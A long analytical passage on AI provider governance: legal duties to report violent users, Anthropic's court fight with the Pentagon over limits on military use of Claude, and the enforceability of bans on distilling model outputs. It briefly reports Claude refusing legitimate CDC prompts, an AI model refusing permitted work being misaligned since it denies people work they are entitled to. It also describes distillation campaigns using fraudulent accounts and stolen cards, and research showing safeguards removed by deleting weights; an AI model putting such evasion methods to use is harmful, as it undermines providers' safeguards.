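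Research on therapists offers a closer comparison. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had introduced a therapist's duty to warn at different times and in different forms. He estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by 5 per cent. Dangerous patients may have avoided therapy or concealed their thoughts, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates changed for many other reasons in those decades, so a single estimate of this size should not settle the question. It does suggest that the dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* had a plausible concern when he predicted that patients would stop confiding.

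These studies measured people's reactions to governments and therapists, and all were published before ChatGPT existed. The effect on chatbot users could be smaller, since many never read about the policy, or larger, since people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine. OpenAI could find out more easily than anyone else by comparing how often users brought up violent thoughts and asked for help with them before and after its announcements of August 2025 and October 2026. It could publish the totals in its Community Safety Report without revealing anyone's conversation.

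### What the law requires

American federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. Congress added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to this requirement in 2024. The law does not require providers to search for any of this. If it did, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, whose searches generally need a warrant, and defendants could try to have the evidence thrown out. Congress could also require OpenAI to report a planned shooting that its staff had discovered, but requiring it to search for such plans would be much harder because it would raise the same problem.

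No equivalent federal duty applies when a user threatens to kill someone. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally bars the services it covers from giving the government the content of users' messages. It makes an exception when a service believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. That exception may help explain why OpenAI requires a threat to be imminent before it reports a user to the police. A non-urgent report might have suited the Tumbler Ridge account, but the Act makes such reports legally riskier for any service it covers. Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled, and the judge in the Tumbler Ridge suits rejected OpenAI's argument that a federal communications privacy law protected the attacker's accounts.

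The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, and the article does not mention imminence. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so the duty starts only when the company becomes aware of such information.

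It is less clear whether the duty covers chatbots. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT fits that description when it stores what users type, but not when it generates text. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, filed under the Act, lists ChatGPT among the services it covers, and Anthropic accepts that the Act applies to certain features of Claude.ai. Neither statement settles whether Article 18 applies to a private conversation with a model. If it does, a provider would probably already be required to call the police about a European user by the time a dozen employees were worried enough to debate doing so.

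One provision of Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. This is a useful safeguard because people can correct a mistake only if they know about it. However, immediate notice could be dangerous while the police are still looking for someone. OpenAI's public account of its referrals does not mention telling users about them.

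British Columbia wants Ottawa to go beyond permitting reports and set reporting thresholds for all AI companies. The Logic reports that the federal government has reconvened an expert panel on online harms amid fears about chatbots. Van Dort (2026) argues in *Closing the Reporting Gap* for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats in general. If a law punished companies only for failing to report, they would send the police every doubtful case, and the 10,000 mistaken referrals in the example would become a realistic number. Limiting the duty to dangers that reviewers had already recognised would avoid much of this. It would work better still if the law also protected companies that decided in good faith, whether or not they reported, and required companies to publish how often they were wrong.

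## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's limits on a government's use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, was over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic knew this customer well but could not monitor what it did with the model. It wanted to keep two limits: no lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision, and no mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would accept no limits beyond the law. When the talks failed, it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluded Claude from its systems.

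### From contract to blacklist

Most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

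Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for the Pentagon, which could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always banned autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

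Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

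Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had led the negotiations and written the memo justifying the designation.

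More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. The company estimated that if the actions stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

### Who decides how the military uses Claude

Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government, citing national security, rejected any restrictions on its use of Anthropic's technology. The government's argument starts from accountability, since voters elect the president and Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, while Amodei is unelected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

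Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An officer should not have to wait for a software company to grant an exception while drones are approaching a base.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He wanted the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for it, and a mistake could kill people. He wanted the limit on surveillance because he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans, far too many for its staff to read, but Claude could combine them into a profile of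 each person.

The reliability argument resembles a crane manufacturer's load limit. Anthropic knows how its models fail, so the Pentagon has good reason to listen to it. But the Pentagon also tests the models itself, and the limit should loosen as the models improve. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, but it can still decline the work, just as a private investigator can turn down a lawful job he finds distasteful.

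The Pentagon's position is a version of the proposal that customers should decide among lawful uses and public authorities should deal with unlawful ones. That works fairly well when the customer is a bank, because an outside regulator can check its lending. When the customer is the Pentagon, the executive branch is both the user and the main enforcer of the law, and much of the evidence is secret. Congress and the courts can still intervene, but only if they find out about the unlawful use.

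### The California ruling

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Section 3252, the law at issue, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, so the law does not cover a company that openly insists on a contract term, even stubbornly.

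Lin also found little evidence of danger. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not do this, and its lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin noted that many defence technology vendors could tamper with their updates. Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

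Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic's speech. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same two limits had been in force for two years, and during that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

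The government had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had not given milder measures the consideration the law requires. The Pentagon's regulations required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

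Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI vendor.

### The appeals ruling

Anthropic's other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, because Congress gave that court sole authority over challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

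The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a person can manipulate a product without a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

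Anthropic had replied that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". It also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of investigating every use of Claude by every major contractor. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost.

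Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the list of verbs as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking a designation.

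I think Henderson's reading is better than the majority's. Every AI developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, and nearly every model refuses some requests. If open, documented restrictions count as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate almost any AI supplier a risk.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the two rulings on the statutes are compatible. Their free speech findings are harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon still gave it a contract. In January, Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term.

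That timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered, and it explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier, but not why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude. Lin was reviewing that government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and a designation, while Katsas was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. That may explain some of the difference between their rulings. Michael's "very close" email fits a contract dispute but fits badly with a real fear of sabotage.

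### Critics and the position now

Lawfare, a site on national security law, criticised both sides soon after the February announcements. It accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a vendor's reliability, but argued that the designation went beyond the statute and that Hegseth's public statements had damaged the government's case. After the appeals ruling, Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

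Eastman's post on a conservative legal blog, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026), welcomed the ruling and said the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is a strong argument for buying from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could do so, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

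The government's best answer is that Claude also reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products, so cancelling one contract would not remove Claude. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules already dealt with subcontractors and noted that Michael's memo had not raised the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

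For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation, the contractor boycott and the ban at other agencies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic supplies Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor and has no further role in deployment. It cannot read the prompts. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to track American protesters, Anthropic could not have learned of it from its own records.

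The company could learn about such use only from others, such as a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals ruling describes media reports of its one known inquiry, in which Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working.

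The Pentagon had some reason to worry, since a supplier that asks about one operation might object to the next. But Anthropic could not read the logs, so asking was almost the only way it could check whether the Pentagon was respecting the contract. If a customer treats such questions as evidence of disloyalty, a supplier in that position can do little more than trust the customer to comply.

An official inside the government but outside the chain of command could check compliance instead. The monitoring tool already produces risk scores, and with the right clearance, the official could examine the highest ones and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms. This would keep operational secrets from Anthropic and spare commanders from having to answer to a company.

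### What it could enforce

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. To sue for a breach, it would have needed evidence from a classified network. The contract still had some force, because officials and their lawyers usually try to follow the terms their department has signed. The Pentagon also fought hard to remove two clauses, which suggests it expected at least some people to follow them.

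Anthropic could also train Claude to refuse. This would work even on a network the company cannot see, but the model often can't identify a request's purpose. A list of phone numbers, for example, might belong to foreign agents or to American journalists. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar mistake during a military operation could get people killed.

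Refusals are safer if the supplier discloses them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before deployment and can reject it, so a commander need not discover a known restriction during a battle. A hidden change would be much closer to the sabotage that Michael described. The D.C. Circuit's reading does not clearly distinguish disclosed restrictions from hidden changes, so it gives suppliers less credit for being open.

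Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. The company can withdraw by declining to provide the next version or to renew the contract. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how long a switch might take. Withdrawal is therefore too slow to stop a particular misuse, though it also won't strand soldiers who are relying on the model that day.

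### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for governments

Anthropic's current usage policy allows it to agree on tailored limits with certain government customers. Its earlier terms with the Pentagon went as far as permitting offensive cyber operations. Once both sides have signed, the customer knows the limits and Anthropic cannot easily add to them. But the public may never see the terms, so a reader of the general policy cannot tell what a particular agency is allowed to do.

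Under its November 2026 policy, OpenAI instead has to review and approve national security uses in advance, and it has principles for such work. It therefore learns the intended purpose before the customer starts, which Anthropic's two prohibitions did not require. But approval leaves more to the provider's judgement. An agency that knows mass surveillance is banned can plan accordingly, but it has to wait for OpenAI's answer about a new project. If OpenAI required separate approval for each project, it would have something closer to a veto than Anthropic had.

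How much power OpenAI keeps depends on the contract. A clause allowing any lawful use would leave few uses that need later approval. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on the same day Hegseth announced the designation. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to a rival, so his opinion is weak evidence about the deal.

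### A limit agreed before the sale

A limit that the customer accepts before buying is easier to defend than a punishment the provider chooses afterwards. The Pentagon had lawyers, months to negotiate and, in Hegseth's words, "many other vendors to choose from". If it rejected the terms, it would lose only access to Claude. A ChatGPT user whose account OpenAI closes on suspicion has already built her work around the service and had no say in the rules.

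An agreed limit also does less harm to bystanders. Unlike OpenAI's search for dangerous users, Anthropic's two clauses did not require scanning harmless people's conversations and could not wrongly flag anyone. But without that scanning, Anthropic would probably never have known about a breach.

The main objection to such limits is that only a few companies make the strongest models, so if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all banned the same military use, their contracts would work like a law that nobody had voted for. The Pentagon could still run an open-weight model or build its own, and Congress could legislate. But these alternatives take time, and the objection becomes stronger as the gap between the leading models and the rest grows. It had less force in February 2026, when Hegseth was telling Anthropic that he could easily replace it.

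Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule creates the opposite problem. It applies to every AI contract the department signs, so a supplier that wants to keep even one limit has to give up the Pentagon as a customer. A buyer is entitled to make that demand. Punishing a supplier that refuses goes further, because other companies then have to consider how much business they would lose by refusing, including from customers who work for the military. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the appeals ruling increases this uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, and its members would have to follow the rule themselves.

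A supplier can end up policing its customer if it keeps interpreting an agreed limit while the customer is using the product. The proposed phone call for exceptions would have put Anthropic in that position, judging a military decision as it happened. The contract could instead let a senior officer override a limit in an emergency and require the Pentagon to report the override to an independent inspector within a few days. No officer would then have to call the company during an attack, and Anthropic could decide afterward whether to renew the contract.

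## Bans on training other models with outputs: do the terms bind?

Most people accept a provider's terms by opening an account, without the months of negotiation that the Pentagon's lawyers had with Anthropic. Those terms usually ban using the model's outputs to train a competing model. The training happens later, on other people's computers, and the people who do it may never have agreed to the terms. The ban also protects the provider's sales, which the rules against fraud and violence mostly do not.

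### The clauses in force

OpenAI's usage policy of November 2026 forbids people to use the company's models or their outputs to produce training material for "alternatives to or substitutes for" its products. Besides copying answers into a training set, the ban covers having ChatGPT score a rival model's answers or choose its training examples. Someone who does this work for another company breaks the rule even if they "do not train the resulting model".

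The ban also covers outputs "later used or supplied" for such training. A law firm that had ChatGPT summarise 50,000 contracts would therefore break it by selling the summaries two years later to a company building a rival chatbot. Research, benchmarking and ordinary product development are still allowed, and OpenAI can agree to exceptions with particular customers.

An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, but let them train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models. Customers could also use outputs to fine-tune, or further train, OpenAI's own models.

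Anthropic forbids training on Claude's outputs without its permission. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, collect similar clauses from other companies. They show that Google bars customers from developing competing models with Gemini, and Microsoft bars them from using Copilot's data to improve "any other AI service". Meta, by contrast, dropped its ban between two versions of its Llama model and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name.

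### Learning from another model's answers

Developers call this kind of training distillation. They send a strong model many questions, record the answers, and train a second model, usually a smaller one, to answer in the same way. The second model gains some of the first one's ability without most of the research and computing behind it. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Meta's Llama on answers collected from ChatGPT to make Alpaca, a small model with similar outputs.

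*US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used technique. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

Providers have a commercial reason to ban training on their outputs, since a rival that copies part of their work can undercut them. OpenAI gives a safety reason in its policy: training on outputs can transfer capabilities without their accompanying safeguards. A distilled model might learn from thousands of answers how to find flaws in software, but its developer doesn't have to watch for suspicious accounts or train the model to refuse criminals.

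### The accusations of 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of breaking its terms, as ITPro reported in *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content*. Just Security, a law and policy site, traces the suspicions to 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

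In February 2026, Anthropic made a much larger accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had been distilling Claude. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports the company's figures of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so Anthropic had to work out that the accounts were connected.

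*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September, it had accused seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the labs used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. Some sent their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and some bought transcripts of Claude's conversations from resellers.

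The US government sided with the companies. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published a memo about industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, and that distillers can deliberately strip out protections. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted the copies' abilities would hold up as companies got better at detecting distillation. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

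On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on model distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted since late 2024 and explained how the companies had disguised their requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

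The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied such accusations, saying that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, includes a fuller reply from Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, as he says, but that doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts or the stolen credit cards.

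Not every Chinese company distilled its rivals' models. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the founder of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, barred its researchers from the practice and accepted slower progress as a result.

Anthropic says it disrupted the campaigns it found, and it has publicised them. The Global Times article also accuses the company of using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the article was responding to a June accusation made in a letter, not a lawsuit. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had asked a court for money or an order to enforce terms of this kind. Microsoft's suit over the misuse of DALL-E rested mainly on stolen keys. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

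### Nobody may own the answer

A software company that owns the copyright in a program can sue anyone who copies it without permission, including people who never saw the licence. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies mostly have no such right over their models' outputs, because American copyright requires a human author.

In 2023, the US Copyright Office gave the example of a user who prompts a model to write a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The model determines the rhymes and words, so the poem has no human author and no copyright. If the user rewrites it heavily, she may own the copyright in her changes, but the AI company still owns no copyright in the poem.

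The providers' contracts are consistent with this. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers assigns them all its rights in the output, "if any", but forbids them to use that output to develop competing models. Anthropic's 2024 terms transferred its rights only to users who complied with them, so it could argue that it had kept the rights in outputs generated for a user who broke the terms by training a model on them. That argument fails if Anthropic had no rights in the outputs to begin with.

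### Relying on the user's promise

Without copyright, a provider has to rely on contract. It must first show that the user agreed to the terms, which is fairly easy. According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts require only reasonable notice and a conspicuous link. In a 2025 case about the fitness service ClassPass, a federal appeals court distinguished three common ways of presenting terms. A site cannot enforce terms it merely posts somewhere on its pages, but it can enforce terms that users must click to accept. A notice beside a sign-in button falls in between. ChatGPT used such a notice when Henderson and Lemley checked, while Anthropic required people to accept its terms before opening an account.

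Even a valid promise may not be enforceable, because state law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights. Congress left some material free for everyone to copy. If a website could ban copying of that material in its terms, it would recreate the right that Congress withheld.

Courts disagree about when copyright law displaces a contract claim over copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract binds only its parties, so it is not equivalent to a copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts still follow that ruling. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York took the opposite view. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright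 law displaced its contract claim because the claim was about copying.

A ban on putting outputs into a training set looks much like Genius's terms, while a ban on defrauding people with outputs does not, because copyright has nothing to do with fraud. Henderson and Lemley therefore expect bans on competition to be less likely to be enforced in court than rules on responsible use.

Competition law adds another difficulty. A company is generally free to choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it makes customers promise not to compete. In 1990, an appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright partly because its licence barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years.

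Providers also have some support. Several scholars have criticised the Genius decision, and another appeals court has held that copyright law does not displace claims over ideas, because ideas fall outside copyright. Extending that reasoning to AI outputs would help OpenAI, though Henderson and Lemley consider the ruling a mistake. In 2025, Melissa Holyoak of the US Federal Trade Commission suggested a different route, saying that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. If the commission brought a case on that basis, OpenAI would not need to sue for breach of contract.

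### Answers on a public website

Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT 5,000 questions about gardening and posts the answers on her website for other gardeners. Ben, a stranger, copies them to train a general chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Henderson and Lemley argue that terms of use do not "run with" the output, so Ana's promise to OpenAI does not bind Ben just because he copied her text.

The answer changes with a few details:

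| Situation | Has Ana broken her promise to OpenAI? | Has Ben broken one? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana posts for gardeners, and Ben has never used ChatGPT | Probably not | No, he never made one |
| Ana posts for gardeners, and Ben has his own ChatGPT account | Probably not | Arguably yes |
| Ana offers the answers as training data for rival chatbots, and Ben has no account | Yes | No |
| Ben pays Ana to collect answers for his chatbot, and he has no account | Yes | No, but OpenAI might accuse him of inducing her to break hers |

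Ben's own account matters because OpenAI forbids users to train competing models on its models' outputs, and does not limit this to outputs they generated themselves. ChatGPT has so many users that many people who seem to be outsiders have agreed to its terms. If Ben trains a competing model on Ana's answers, OpenAI could argue that he has broken the terms he accepted when he signed up for help planning a holiday. A court might well find that argument surprising, and the copyright problem would remain.

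Ana's position is less certain than it appears in the table. The words "later used or supplied", read literally, could make her responsible for what Ben did, even if she knew nothing about it. American courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, so OpenAI would probably need to show that she intended the training or at least knew about it. She might have a better claim against Ben than OpenAI does, because copyright could protect her edits and her selection of the answers.

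The resellers in Anthropic's September report are a commercial version of Ana's case. Whoever generated the transcripts and sold them for training presumably broke a promise to Anthropic, but a lab that only bought them may not have promised anything. A lab that opened thousands of accounts under false names is in a weaker position, since somebody accepted the terms on its behalf. It may also have committed fraud, which Anthropic could pursue without relying on the training ban.

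### Proving a loss

Even if OpenAI won on all these points, it would have trouble proving how much money it had lost. Suppose a customer paid $200,000 for outputs and then released a competing model. OpenAI already has the $200,000. To claim more, it would have to show how many customers it had lost because of those outputs, rather than because the rival had good engineers, other training data or lower prices.

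OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes this somewhat easier. It generally excludes claims for lost profits, but not when the customer has broken the restrictions on use. It also caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, so a customer that deliberately distilled OpenAI's models could owe far more than $200,000, while one that broke the rule by mistake normally could not.

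The agreement sends disputes to private arbitration, which would not create a precedent. Under its older terms, OpenAI could still ask a court to order someone to stop abusing its service. Such an order would help against an American start-up that was still collecting outputs, but much less against a lab in China that had already trained its model. Closing the lab's accounts is also faster and cheaper than going to court.

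### A study of six services' terms

OpenAI and Anthropic control how people use outputs, but leave them responsible for the consequences. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement from an EU consumer's perspective. It covers two services from large technology companies (Gemini and Copilot), two from newer American ones (ChatGPT and Claude) and two from elsewhere (DeepSeek and the French service Le Chat). The analysis is based on the 21 documents that made up their terms in November 2025.

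Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them. In 57 cases only one of them found the relevant information, and in 29 they gave different answers. Together these cases made up about a quarter of all the answers, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled them with the two readers. Both readers had practised on similar documents and still differed this often, so an ordinary user has little chance of understanding everything in the contract.

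All six services made users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for outputs. None explained how users could control what the model produced. Yet all except DeepSeek barred users from training models on the outputs. Every provider except Google stated in its terms that it could train its own models on users' conversations unless they opted out. Anthropic could do so even after an opt-out if the user had rated an answer.

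Pandit and colleagues call this an unfair trade-off, partly because the training ban treats commercial rivals and hobbyists alike. They recommend that providers stop restricting outputs that users are responsible for. Under EU law, a consumer contract term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The study concludes that some of the terms are potentially unfair, which gives authorities a reason to investigate but does not establish that anyone has broken the law.

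Responsibility and restrictions can reasonably go together, as when someone who hires a car is liable for damage and may not race it. But the comparison with OpenAI's terms fails because the hire company owns the car, whereas OpenAI tells users that they own the output. Drivers also control the car, while users can only reword their requests and hope for a better answer.

The study covers consumer terms but not advertising, help pages or business contracts. It therefore leaves out, for example, OpenAI's promise in its May 2025 business agreement not to train on customers' data without their explicit consent. Several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also changed their terms since the study. OpenAI's current ban on training with outputs applies only to substitutes for its products, so a hobbyist who trains a small model to label photographs of birds probably doesn't break it.

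### Safety or market position

OpenAI's safety argument is most convincing when applied to large labs that copy the most advanced abilities. A person who wants a chatbot without safeguards doesn't need to distil ChatGPT, because open-weight models are already available and their protections are easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3 per cent of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, was enough to remove them. But distillation could help a lab that wants abilities no open-weight model has yet to get them sooner.

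But OpenAI's ban covers models that would compete with its own, whether or not they would be dangerous. A rival with stricter safeguards than ChatGPT's would break the rule just as one with none would, which is hard to explain by safety alone. The older terms made exceptions for models that customers kept to themselves and for improvements to OpenAI's own models, and these also fit a commercial purpose better than a safety one.

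These bans have a defensible commercial purpose, because companies would have less reason to pay for expensive new models if competitors could freely copy them as soon as they appeared. But the argument is awkward for AI companies because they trained their own models largely on other people's writing, generally without asking.

A provider's self-interest is a good reason to give less weight to its judgement about who has broken the rule, though it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. OpenAI may hold back a competitor by banning someone who trains a model on its outputs, while it gains little from banning a romance fraudster. The same rules can discourage useful research. Henderson and Lemley report that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, and that the image company Midjourney threatened legal costs in its terms while researchers were studying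 whether image models infringed copyright.

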